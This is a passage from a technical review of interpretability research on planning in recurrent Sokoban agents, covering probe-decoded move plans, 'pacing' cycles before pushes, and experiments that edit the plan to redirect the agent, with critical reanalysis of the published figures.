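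These scores are lower than Bush's partly because they were calculated differently. Taufeeque and colleagues calculate one F1 score from pooled counts instead of averaging a separate score for each answer. They probably exclude "never", because otherwise F1 would equal accuracy, and 72.3% would be no better than answering "never" for every square. Excluding "never" lowers Bush's one-square scores for layer 2 to 92% for boxes and 82% for the agent. Harder levels and the departure label, which was also harder to decode in Bush's agent, could explain the rest of the gap.

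In both agents, the probes predict box moves better than agent moves. Bush and colleagues saw the same pattern when they drew the decoded moves as arrows on the board. Most errors in the agent's decoded path were on stretches where it walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first plans routes for the boxes and then works out where the agent needs to walk.

In the FAR.AI agent, the box probe also correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, on levels where the agent has at most 120 steps. This figure counts only moves that happened, so unlike the F1 score, it doesn't penalise the probe for arrows on squares that no box ever crosses.

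In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues showed that single channels of the same network's hidden state predict future moves without a probe. Some channels are accurate for moves up to about ten steps away, and others from there to the end of the episode. These long-term channels also contain information that the labels leave out. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the box-direction label records only the first crossing, but a long-term channel is active for the second well before the first box has moved.

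### A map of moves instead of a list

A network could also store a plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict the action the agent would take $n$ steps later, for each $n$ from 1 to 10. Such an action isn't tied to any one square, so each probe received a layer's entire cell state and so had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe.

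These probes were only somewhat more accurate than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not plan by listing actions to carry out in order. They think the small advantage comes from the arrows, which give some information about the next few moves but usually leave open which path the agent will take first. Their test rules out only a list that a linear probe can read. Still, the same kind of probe decodes the arrows easily, so it would be odd for the network to store its main plan in a form that is so much harder to decode. The FAR.AI network also fits this conclusion, since its channels for the agent's next action are accurate only for that action.

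A map of box directions is an incomplete plan because it doesn't give the order in which the agent will push the boxes or its path from one box to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained extra probes to predict which box the agent will move next (F1 of 74.2%) and which target it will fill next (F1 of 54.3%). The results suggest that the network's activations contain some information about order, though the probes recover it less reliably than the routes. The team still treats the box directions as the plan, arguing that they contain most of what is needed to solve a level.

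### How the decoded plan changes during a pause

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes and decoded its state after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 for both labels rose over these steps in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that F1 for box directions rose in their agent. They measured plan length in two ways, by following the chain of arrows from each box and by counting all squares with an arrow. Both lengths grew during the thinking steps, including between the three ticks of a single step.

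Averages like these don't show how a plan changes on any one level, so Bush and colleagues built levels by hand and drew the decoded box arrows at each tick or step. The arrows often grow forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, or from both until the two parts meet. Several routes can grow during the same tick.

Some routes also disappear. In one level, the first arrows lead a box down through a corridor to the middle target. This route is short, but the box would block the corridor, and the agent could never reach the side it has to push from next. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it. In another level, the arrows of the first three ticks lead two boxes to the same target, which is the only one that one of the boxes can reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows for the other box lead elsewhere.

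The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing:

- **Added walls.** When a new wall blocked a decoded route, the arrows switched to another route in all five levels they show.
- **Removed walls.** When a missing wall opened a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in three levels out of five. In the other two, they kept to the longer route.
- **No agent.** On boards without an agent, the arrows still linked boxes to targets, though in some levels they later vanished.

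For the two levels where the arrows did not follow the shortcut, Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones.

These revisions are the most interesting decoding evidence because an agent that always drew the shortest route and never reconsidered it could not produce them. But they are selected examples, on levels designed to make the plans easy to see. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and they don't count how often a revision makes a plan better or worse. The FAR.AI agent fails on one level by pushing a box onto a target, pushing it off to make room for a second box, then bringing the first one back, and repeating this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues say such cases are rare.

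### Settling or improving

Both groups calculate F1 by comparing the plan in the agent's state with the agent's own later moves, not with a correct solution. A plan to push a box into a corner would get a perfect score if the agent then did so. So the rise in F1 during a pause is not direct evidence that the plan gets better, though both groups describe it as refinement.

Some rise in F1 is expected for any plan that changes gradually. F1 measures how well $P_k$, the plan decoded after tick $k$ of the pause, matches what the agent does afterwards. If the stored plan guides the agent, those actions depend heavily on $P_{15}$, the plan at the end of the pause. A gradually changing plan will usually be closer to $P_{15}$ at tick 14 than at tick 3, whether the changes are good, bad or random, so F1 could rise even if every change made the plan worse. Growth in the plan's length doesn't establish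 improvement either, since a route to the wrong target also gets longer as the network extends it.

Success rates can separate the two cases because they don't depend on what the agent was going to do anyway. The FAR.AI agent solves more medium levels with a pause than without one, so its plans improve on average, though not necessarily wherever F1 rises. On the levels that it solves only without the pause, its plan presumably also settles, but on a worse route. On the many levels that it solves with the same return either way, the pause may only let the network complete a route before the agent starts walking rather than while it walks.

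The decoded plan is more closely linked to the outcome in the corridor levels. Bush and colleagues show the plans for five levels with 14-square corridors, all of which the agent fails without thinking steps. In all five, the path decoded after the third tick leads straight into the box beside the entrance, and that push blocks the corridor. After five thinking steps, the decoded plan has the agent push the box out of the way, and the agent solves all five levels.

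A more general test would take the plan decoded at each tick, follow its arrows in a simulator and check whether they lead to a solution. This is hard because the box arrows don't specify the order of the pushes. A simpler test would check only whether each box has an unbroken route to a target of its own.

A further complication is that Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode when training their probe, because the plan is still forming then. Thinking steps take place at the very start of a level, so the team applied the probe to states unlike those in its training data. If the network stores an unfinished plan in a slightly different form, the probe would miss part of it. F1 would then start too low and rise as the state came to resemble the training data, even if the plan changed little.

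Bush and colleagues did not exclude the opening steps, but they trained their probes only on states after the last tick of a step, so the readings after the first and second ticks have a milder version of the same problem. F1 rises in both agents, so the missing training data probably doesn't fully explain the rise. Single channels of the FAR.AI network also show routes growing over the first few ticks, and reading a channel directly requires no training data.

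### Why a readable plan might not be used

Even an accurate probe meets only the prediction half of the definition of a causally represented plan, since the network may not use the information to choose moves. The DRC might use a map of the squares the agent will cross only to compute its value output, which depends on how many steps the level will take.

There is some evidence that the state supports such an estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the value output from a layer's activations averaged over the whole board. It explained between 95.2% and 99.5% of the variance, depending on the layer. They think the probe indirectly counts the squares that the agent will step on. So training favors accurate representations of future moves whether or not the policy uses them, and a high F1 score doesn't show which is the case.

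A probe can also pick up activations that play no part in choosing moves, because training gives weight to anything that helps predict the label. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) report that the earlier probes gave weight both to the channels that store planned moves and to channels that were only correlated with them. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation". Editing the network's state along a probe's weights will therefore change some irrelevant activations, and may have only a weak effect even if the network does follow its plan.

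## Pacing before the first push

Experimenters imposed all the pauses described so far, but the FAR.AI agent sometimes delays without any intervention. It walks a few steps without touching a box, returns to where it was, and then starts to push. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and suggest that it gives the network more computation before a move the agent can't undo. If they are right, the agent has learned to exploit the thinking-time effect. But an undecided or slightly undertrained agent would also walk in circles.

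### Cycles and their cost

A cycle is a run of moves that returns the agent and every box to the squares they occupied earlier. Pacing means making cycles without touching a box. On the medium validation levels, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles, or about one for every four levels. They merged overlapping cycles, so two laps of the same loop count as one.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a level where the agent walks back and forth between a few squares before it pushes anything, then solves the level. When it gets six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. They chose this level as an illustration from the first ten that the agent solved faster with thinking time, so we can't infer from it how common the pattern is.

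Pacing costs reward through both the step penalty and the discount. In a level that takes 30 moves, a four-step cycle at the start lowers the discounted value of the finishing bonus from about 4.0 to 3.6. Counting only that bonus, the cycle pays for itself if it multiplies the chance of solving the level by at least

$$\frac{1}{0.97^4} \approx 1.13,$$

for example by raising it from 80% to just over 90%. The average training level can't meet this condition, because the agent already solves about 99% of them. Pacing can therefore increase reward only if the agent does it mainly on levels that it would otherwise be likely to fail.

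Yet the agent still paces after two billion steps of training. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that walking is a safe way to wait. The agent can always undo a walk but not a push, and the network runs for three more ticks at each step. A four-step cycle adds 12 ticks, as many as Bush's agent needed before its first move to avoid the trap in the levels with 14-square corridors, so even a short walk could make a difference. Bush's agent doesn't need to walk to gain time, because it gets the same 0.01 penalty for standing still as for moving.

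This explanation contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that pacing supplies computation the network can use. The second is that training rewards pacing for that reason, rather than just failing to remove it. The third, which goes furthest, is that the agent represents its own need for more time.

### When the agent paces

Most cycles start in the first five steps of a level. Extra computation should be most valuable then, because the plan is still forming and the agent has made few or no pushes. But the unfinished plan also makes moves in the wrong direction most likely then, so the timing fits both explanations.

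Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent's decoded plan at the start of a cycle with its plans at the same time steps in levels where it was not in a cycle. The F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% in the comparison group. F1 is lower early in a level anyway, but matching the time steps controls for this, so the difference suggests that the agent tends to pace when its plan is worse than usual.

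Plans also improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60 outside them. On medium-difficulty levels, the rates were 1.40 and 0.84. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) cite this faster improvement as a sign that the agent "seeks test-time compute when needed".

The faster improvement adds less than it seems to, because a worse plan has more room to improve. A plan with an F1 of 51% is 49 points short of a perfect score, while one at 68% is 32 points short. Dividing the rates by these gaps gives

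$$\frac{0.96}{49} \approx 0.020, \qquad \frac{0.60}{32} \approx 0.019.$$

So in both groups the plan closes about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score per step. A perfect score is probably out of reach for any linear probe, and with a lower ceiling the plans in cycles would close a smaller share of the gap than the others. A step of pacing therefore doesn't seem to improve the plan more than any other step. The hypothesis requires only that the plan improve before the agent commits itself, not that it improve faster during pacing, since both kinds of step run three ticks.

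The improvement is also small. At 0.96 points per step, a four-step cycle would raise F1 from 51% to about 55%, still well below the comparison group's 68%. However, F1 averages over many squares, so a small rise could include a decisive correction, such as a different first push.

Difficulty can also confound comparisons between levels. In a hard position, the agent might wander because it has no clear next move, and its plan might change rapidly because it is still far from complete. The cycles and the rapid plan changes would then occur together even if the cycles did nothing useful. Matching by time step doesn't rule this out. A better test varies the amount of computation on the same level.

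### Replacing the walk with a pause

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the simpler one, they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of every level, which removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps of play. The levels and weights were the same, so whether the agent walks in circles depends on how much computation the network has done on the level before the agent starts to move, not only on the level's difficulty.

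In the other test, they stopped the agent just before each recorded cycle and replaced the cycle's $N$ steps with $N$ thinking steps, during which the agent stood still. They then let it play on. In at least 60% of levels, the game went through the same states as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps. A typical complete solution in the training set is 30 steps long.

After the replacement, the agent did not start a new cycle on the next step in 86.7% of cases, and did not start one within $N$ steps in 82.4%. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues write that this result "confirms" that the network uses cycles to form a plan, but that is too strong. They chose moments when a cycle was about to start, so both figures would be 0% without any intervention, and almost any disturbance to the network's state might raise them by breaking up some of the cycles.

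For comparison, after a real cycle the agent had no further cycle within $N$ steps in 98.8% of cases, so thinking steps seem slightly less effective than walking the cycle. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted cycles. If the agent immediately repeats a real cycle, the two laps overlap and count as one cycle.

The matching trajectories are better evidence than the missing cycles. An arbitrary disturbance might stop the agent from circling, but there is no reason to expect the same 30 steps afterward. The result suggests that walking and standing still bring the network to much the same plan. Some of the agreement would occur anyway, because many Sokoban levels leave little choice once the agent has started on a sensible solution.

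A useful control would skip the cycle without replacing it. The experimenter would restore the network's state from just before the cycle, force the move the agent originally made after it, and let the agent continue. This is possible because a cycle ends in the position where it began. If the agent then played just as well, it did not need the computation it did during the cycle. If it failed more often, that computation must have been useful.

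Even then, the useful computation might not be planning. As with forced thinking time, the network could be running a heuristic that needs several steps to use information from distant parts of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues argue against this, partly on the grounds that the ResNet plays worse even though it can draw on a larger area of the board in a single pass. They call their case weak evidence, which seems right, since the ResNet differs from the DRC in many other ways.

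### Accidents and indecision

Pacing may be just a small flaw that training has not yet removed. The training objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, which could preserve a few needless moves. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that training was long enough to eliminate cycles, because their ResNet, trained for just as long, almost never makes them. But the ResNet was under much more pressure during training to avoid cycles. It has no memory, so when it returns to an earlier position it computes the same move probabilities as before and can easily get stuck in a loop. A cycle can make it fail the level, while the DRC loses only a few steps. The researchers believe training would probably have removed moderately harmful cycles too, but this comparison can't establish that.

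Some of the DRC's cycles are probably accidents. A quarter of the early ones still occur when the network is given six thinking steps, which should be enough time to form a plan on most levels.

A handmade level shows another way cycles can arise. It has one box next to a target, and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths, one to the right and one to the left. The agent first walks three steps to the right as the path that the agent-direction probe decodes grows towards the box. The path connects after the third step. The agent then turns round, walks back to the start and takes the left path.

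Extra computation could not have made this detour worthwhile, because either path would have worked. By the time the agent turns round, the right path has become three steps shorter and the left path, including the way back, three steps longer, so the agent gives up a six-step advantage. This looks like indecision between two routes, and the researchers would count it as a cycle if it happened in ordinary levels.

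It is unclear how often this kind of wavering happens. The level is unlike the training levels, which have four boxes, and equally good routes don't always cause wavering. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network settled on one within about two steps, because the slightly stronger route suppressed the other. That choice was about where to push a box, while in the first level the agent had to choose where to walk.

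Indecision would also explain most of the evidence for useful pacing. An undecided agent has a worse plan than usual. Thinking steps let the network settle on a route before the agent moves, so the cycle disappears and the agent follows the route it would have chosen anyway. The replacement test doesn't show whether the agent paces to gain time or because the network hasn't finished computing. The extra steps may be useful in both cases, but only in the first has training reinforced the pacing because of the time it provides.

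### Giving agents a cheaper way to wait

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by training new agents with a NOOP action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. If agents walk in circles only to gain time, these new agents should learn to stand still instead. If the cycles are accidents or result from switching between routes, adding a NOOP should not remove them. For example, an agent whose plan points first right and then left would still walk right and then left.

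The researchers trained the agents for 800 million steps with three random seeds. The agents used NOOPs, actions that leave the game state unchanged, in place of walking. Counting each NOOP as a one-step cycle, the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed about constant. This is the best evidence that training rewards the delay itself. It also partly answers the objection from indecision, because an agent that has learned to stand still while its plan is unsettled gains time, whatever the reason it is unsettled.

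The constant total is a little surprising, since one would expect the agent to wait more when waiting is penalized less. The total may stay constant because the first few steps provide most of the benefit. This would fit the results for forced thinking time, where success stopped rising after six steps.

The substitution may have other explanations. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it has little left to gain, so the action with the smallest penalty is usually best. If the totals include steps taken after that point, some of the NOOPs are unrelated to planning. Counting only NOOPs before the first push would avoid this problem.

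The original agent can also stand still by walking into a wall, at the normal step penalty. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that it "remains mostly still" in one level that it has made unsolvable. Since it has only four moves, something must be blocking it. So the agent could already wait in some places before the retraining, which reduced the penalty for waiting and made it possible everywhere.

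The new agents also played worse. With a smaller penalty for NOOPs, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as similar performance, which is hard to accept because the share of failed levels rose by a third, from 30% to 40%, and the fall is about twice as large as the gain from six forced thinking steps. The new agents solved 60% after 800 million training steps, while the original agent solved 66.6% of medium levels after only 500 million and 70.4% after a billion.

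With three seeds, part of the fall in success could be chance. The NOOP probably made the agents learn less well rather than making good play impossible, because an agent can always ignore an action it doesn't need. For example, an agent that can't yet solve many levels can reduce its losses by standing still, but it then gets less practice at pushing boxes. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the lower success even though the NOOP lets agents think at a smaller penalty.

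The main finding, that NOOPs replaced walking, still holds despite the fall. But the fall makes the constant total harder to interpret, because a weaker agent may need a different amount of thinking time and may also make more accidental cycles. The experiment also can't establish that standing still helped these agents as much as walking helped the original one.

A more direct test of whether pacing increases reward would start from positions where the original agent is about to pace. In half of the runs, the experimenter would block the first step of the cycle and make the agent take its next-best move. Training should reinforce pacing only where the agent earns more reward in the runs with a cycle than in the blocked runs.

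Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent gradually learns which levels need extra thought. If so, cycles should become rarer on easy levels during training but persist on hard ones. Counting cycles at different stages of training would test this without training new agents.

### Does the agent represent a need for time?

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write that their results suggest the network is "deliberately using more computation by pacing". For the pacing to be deliberate in the ordinary sense, and not just a habit that training has rewarded, the agent would have to start pacing because something in the network detected that the plan wasn't ready.

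To look for a related signal, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the activations for the whole board whether the agent is currently in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a constant guess that the agent is always in one. The constant guess finds every cycle step, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share $p$ of steps that are in cycles. Then

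$$\frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.128, \qquad p \approx 0.07,$$

so the agent was in a cycle on only about 7% of the steps in the test data. The probe does better than the constant guess, but much worse than the probes for future moves. A sparse version with only five nonzero weights also scored 31.0%, so the full probe found nothing useful beyond a handful of activations. The researchers concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

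The low score is weak evidence against this kind of representation. The probe's training data left out the first five steps of each level, when most cycles start, so the probe learned from the less typical cycles that come later. The label is also awkward because an agent taking its first step away from a square is in a cycle only if it will later come back.

Being in a cycle is different from needing more time, since a network could register that its plan is incomplete without recording that the agent is walking in a loop. A better label would be whether pausing at this point would change the agent's next push. Experimenters could obtain this label by running the agent twice from the same position and network state, once with thinking steps and once without. If a probe could predict the result before the pause, the network would contain information about whether more computation was worthwhile.

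But the agent could pace usefully without representing that it needs more time. Suppose that it pushes a box only when the planned route for that box is strongly active, and otherwise follows weaker activity, which may lead it one way and then another. It would then walk in circles whenever its plan was incomplete, and training could preserve the habit because the delay helps on difficult levels. This mechanism is only a possibility, but it is consistent with all the results on pacing, including the probe's low score. To show that the agent does represent a need for time, researchers would have to find the signal and edit it. Switching it on should make the agent pace even when its plan is complete, and switching it off should make it push too early.

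## Editing the plan and watching the agent

Both later groups changed the activations that a probe decodes as, for example, "the next box to leave this square goes left". They then let the game continue and checked whether the agent acted in line with the edit. This tests the causal half of the definition, which decoding alone cannot test.

The edits change what the agent does, but how reliably depends on the kind of move and level. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's own path in at least 90% of their levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues did so in only 7% of their trials. The two groups' results are much closer for box moves.

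### Two ways to change a decoded move

Adding a linear probe's weight vector for an answer to the activations always raises the score, or logit, for that answer. This is how Bush and colleagues edit the plan. To mark a square with answer $k$, such as "right", they add the probe's vector for that answer to the 32 cell-state values at the square, in one layer:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding a fixed multiple of the probe vector made their agent choose random actions. They looked instead for the smallest change that would raise the logit to a chosen value $\alpha$. If $h$ stands for the activations at a square and $p$ for the probe's weight vector, the solution is

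$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

Only movement along $p$ changes the logit, so the smallest edit that raises the logit to $\alpha$ is along $p$. If the logit is already at least $\alpha$, the edit does nothing. The team also set the logits of conflicting directions to zero so that the old arrow would not interfere with the new one.

Suppose there are only two activations, with $p = (3,4)$, $h = (1,\,0.5)$ and $\alpha = 10$. The logit starts at $3 + 2 = 5$, and $\lVert p\rVert^2 = 25$. The smallest edit adds $5/25 = 0.2$ of $p$, which gives $h' = (1.6,\,1.3)$ and a logit of 10. Adding all of $p$ gives $(4,\,4.5)$ and a logit of 30, and moves the state five times as far.

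Suppose a rival direction has the weight vector $q = (4,-3)$. Its logit is 2.5 both before and after the smallest edit, because $q$ is at right angles to $p$. Subtracting $0.1q$ from the edited vector gives $(1.2,\,1.6)$, which sets the rival's logit to zero and leaves the target's at 10. Real probe vectors may not be at right angles, and then changing one logit also changes the other.

The methods also behave differently when the experimenter repeats an edit at every step. The smallest-change edit raises the logit back to $\alpha$ only if it has fallen below $\alpha$, while the additive edit adds another full copy of $w_k$ each time. The strength of a repeated additive edit therefore depends on how quickly earlier copies fade. If a share $r$ of each edit survives until the next, and nothing else interferes, the total builds up to $w_k/(1-r)$, which is twice the intended amount when half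 survives.

An edit that is too strong can put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary play. Every hidden-state value in the real network lies between −1 and 1, but adding a large vector can produce values far outside that range. This may be why fixed additions broke the FAR.AI agent's play. Bush and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they scaled their vectors by different amounts. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones succeeded less often than moderate ones.

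### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels in which the agent can choose between a short route and a long one, and normally chooses the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either of two routes. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. Each set has 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

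To edit the agent's plan, the researchers add the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route at every step of the game. "Never" means that the agent will not step on that square again or that no box will leave it again. They also add a direction on one square, which is the first square of the long route in Agent-Shortcut levels and the box's starting square in Box-Shortcut levels. They stop adding the direction once the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route.

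For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the edits succeeded, with the standard deviation across five trained probes or five random ones:

| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
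| Box-Shortcut, trained | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

One of the published figures must be slightly off, because five identical results on 200 levels would each be a multiple of 0.5%, and 98.8% is not. This doesn't affect the comparison.

The trained vectors do much better than the random ones on average, but the random vectors' results vary widely. Their five success rates average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one is 69% or higher. So at least one random probe made the agent take the longer route in more than two thirds of the levels, even though its vectors were unrelated to the agent's plan.

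The likely reason is that these levels offer only two routes. Disrupting the network's processing of the short route at every step can leave the long route as the only one it can follow. A stricter control would add a trained vector for the wrong direction to the same squares. If disruption alone were enough, the agent would still take the long route. This objection applies least to the box edits in layer 3, where random vectors succeeded in only 4.1% of levels and trained ones in 80.6%.

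The "never" vector raises a further problem that random vectors don't control for. Every wall square is labelled "never", because neither the agent nor a box can ever occupy it. A probe could therefore rely partly on activations that mark walls, and adding its vector to the short route might make the network treat that route as walled off. The edit would then be changing the network's representation of the board rather than its plan. Researchers could measure how far this happens by training another probe to detect walls and applying it after the edit.

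Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the direction edits, leaving out the "never" edits. Success fell for both kinds of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path mainly by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when planning routes for boxes. The imaginary-wall explanation would also predict a fall in success, but it explains less clearly why the fall is larger for the agent. Either way, the box edits are better evidence that the directions themselves matter, because their success depends less on blocking the alternative.

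Adding directions on two or three squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and did harm when they were strong. Bush and colleagues attribute the harm to strong edits pushing the network's state too far from anything it normally produces. At moderate strength, a direction on one square was enough, so the network had to complete the rest of the route itself. In the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps follows the long route. This is guaranteed on the edited squares, because the researchers add the probe's own vectors to the layer they decode. The new arrows on unedited squares are more informative, because they show the network extending the plan that the edit started.

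The results by layer also confirm that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to causal importance. The one-square box probes were equally accurate in layers 1 and 3, but edits to layer 3 succeeded 24 percentage points more often. Layer 2 had the most accurate box probe, but the success rate of its edits fell between those of the other two layers. Layer 3 feeds the output, so an edit there may affect the choice of move before the other layers can counteract it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's own path was easier to redirect by editing layer 1 than by editing layer 2.

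### Single moves on difficult levels

The Shortcut levels are simple, and their two routes make it easier for an edit to work. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether edits also work in ordinary play by counting how often the agent made the move the edit was meant to produce, across 24,000 trials on difficult Boxoban levels.

They report an average over all the trials and a best case over 8,000 data points. The numbers fit three trials per position, one for each direction other than the one the agent would have chosen. The best case would then be the share of positions in which at least one of the three edits worked. This matches how the team later described the test. In 2025 they repeated it on 10,000 transitions, but edited path channels, which are channels of the hidden state that each stand for planned moves in one direction, instead of using probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025),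 in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their paper on path channels, compare the results:

| What the researchers edited | Average success | At least one direction works |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions, by probe | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, by probe | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Box channels | not reported | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | not reported | 53.2% |
| Box and agent channels together | not reported | 88.1% |

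An agent moving at random would make each of its four moves a quarter of the time. The box edits succeeded about twice as often as that, so they did more than make the agent's behaviour random. The agent edits succeeded much less often than random movement would, which suggests that the agent usually acted as it would have without them.

The best-case figures are less impressive than they look, because the experimenter has three chances at each position. If the three edits succeeded or failed independently, at least one would work in

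$$1-(1-0.493)^3 \approx 87\%$$

of positions for boxes and 20% for the agent. The reported figures of 82.5% and 20.7% are close to this. The average is therefore the better measure of how well an experimenter can steer the agent in a chosen direction. It may also be a little harsh, because on an ordinary level some of the alternative moves are impossible. A wall may block the box, or the agent may have no way to reach the side it would have to push from.

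Taufeeque and colleagues consider the box result conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and uses it, though they found very little evidence of search in the probes. Their claim about a plan seems right, given how they define one. Editing one stored box direction changes the agent's behaviour to match about half the time, on levels not designed to make this easy, so the stored directions help determine what the agent does.

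Editing the channels directly worked better than editing along the probe's weights. The team takes this as a sign that the probes also pick up channels merely correlated with the plan. The evidence is strong for the agent's moves, where the score rose from 20.7% to 53.2%, but weak for boxes, where it rose only from 82.5% to 86.3% and the margins of error (2.5 and 2.1 points) overlap.

The team also edited channels that hold only the agent's next action, and these edits controlled its move in about 99% of cases. The weaker results therefore can't be explained by channel editing being too crude to control this network. The 99% figure isn't evidence of planning, though, because these channels contain nothing about later moves.

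### Why edits to the agent's path succeed in one study and rarely in the other

The results for the agent's own path appear to conflict. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in 90% to 99% of levels, while the probe edits to the FAR.AI agent worked in 7% of trials. No experiment has varied the differences between the studies one at a time, so any explanation is partly inference. But several results suggest that the two agents need not work very differently.

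The difference in levels probably matters most. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent has to walk some distance before it reaches any box, and both paths lead to the same place, so the box plan is compatible with either one. On an ordinary level, the agent is often pushing a box or walking to the side from which it has to push, so the box plan largely determines its next move. An edit that changes only the agent's path then conflicts with the box plan.

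The FAR.AI network's internal connections support this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that its agent channels copy planned pushes from the box channels, shifted by one square to where the agent will stand, and then add the walking steps that lead to each push. If the experimenter changes the agent's direction just before a push, the box channels can restore the old direction at the next tick. The team explains the 53.2% score in a similar way, saying that agent channels affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing and that the test included pushes. If the edits worked on every walking step and never on a push, 53.2% would be the share of steps on which the agent walks. Scoring walking steps and pushes separately would show whether this is the case.

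A handmade level provides more direct evidence because it involves the same agent and probe as the 7% result. It is the level with two equally good paths to a box, where the agent turns back after three steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent-direction probe to mark either path on the first step, the agent followed that path without the detour. The probe had less influence in levels with more possible routes, where box-direction edits guided the agent better. They conclude that the network gives priority to the box plan and uses the agent's directions as secondary guidance. This fits Bush and colleagues' suggestion that their agent plans box routes first.

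The studies also differ in how much they edit. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short path as "never" and renewed the marks at every step, so the network could not restore that path. When they left out those marks, agent edits were much less successful. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of individual moves and did not block the alternative path.

The trials also differ in how they define success. Solving a whole level by the long route may be easier than making a single specified move, because with only two paths available, the agent needs to make just one unusual choice. Once it has gone some way along the long path, continuing is usually sensible, and the marks on the short path make it less likely to turn back. A trial on an ordinary level may instead require a move that serves no purpose, such as a step away from the box the agent is about to push.

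Smaller technical differences could also contribute. Bush's agent probe learned arrival labels, while Taufeeque's learned departure labels. Bush and colleagues edit only the cell state, which seems to be the less important half of the recurrent state in the FAR.AI agent. When the FAR.AI team replaced the cell state with its average at the first tick of every step, performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Cell-state edits could still be the stronger ones, because an addition to the cell state also passes into the hidden state at the next update.

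Swapping the tests would be the simplest way to find out which differences matter. Researchers could run Taufeeque's smallest-change edits on Agent-Shortcut levels, with and without the "never" marks, and Bush's additive edits on single walking steps in ordinary levels. If the explanation above is right, the FAR.AI agent should be easy to redirect in the Agent-Shortcut levels, and Bush's agent should be hard to redirect just before a push.

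### When the agent overrides an edit

The agent doesn't follow every edited box direction either. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it avoids edited pushes that would make the level unsolvable. They found that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually came up with a better one and followed it.

The researchers show the second effect in a nearly empty level. For the first four steps, they edited the box directions along a roundabout route, and the agent took those steps as directed. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the network produced a simpler route from the new position, and the agent abandoned the rest of the roundabout one.

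The team interprets this as replanning, in which the network keeps computing during play and replaces a bad plan with a better one. If so, the failure of some edits would be evidence of planning, because an agent that only followed stored arrows would push a box into a corner whenever an edited arrow pointed there.

The old direction could also return after an edit simply because most of the network's state still supports it, without the network evaluating the new direction as worse. An edit changes the activations on a few squares but leaves the picture of the board, the arrows on neighbouring squares and much of the rest of the recurrent state unchanged. The network recomputes its state from all of these at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can leave the network with contradictory information.

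The result in the nearly empty level counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The agent had taken four imposed steps by the time the edits stopped, so the network couldn't just return to its original plan and had to work out at least part of a new route from its current position. But it could do this without evaluating plans. The hypothetical agent that always draws arrows along the shortest route would also abandon a roundabout one as soon as the experimenter let it redraw the arrows. It would be replanning only in the sense of computing the same kind of route from a new starting point.

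A 2025 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that the network can keep an imposed plan if the plan is complete enough. They started the network with a state that already contained two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of complete, the network finished both and then kept the longer one, because that route's activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network kept the shorter one.

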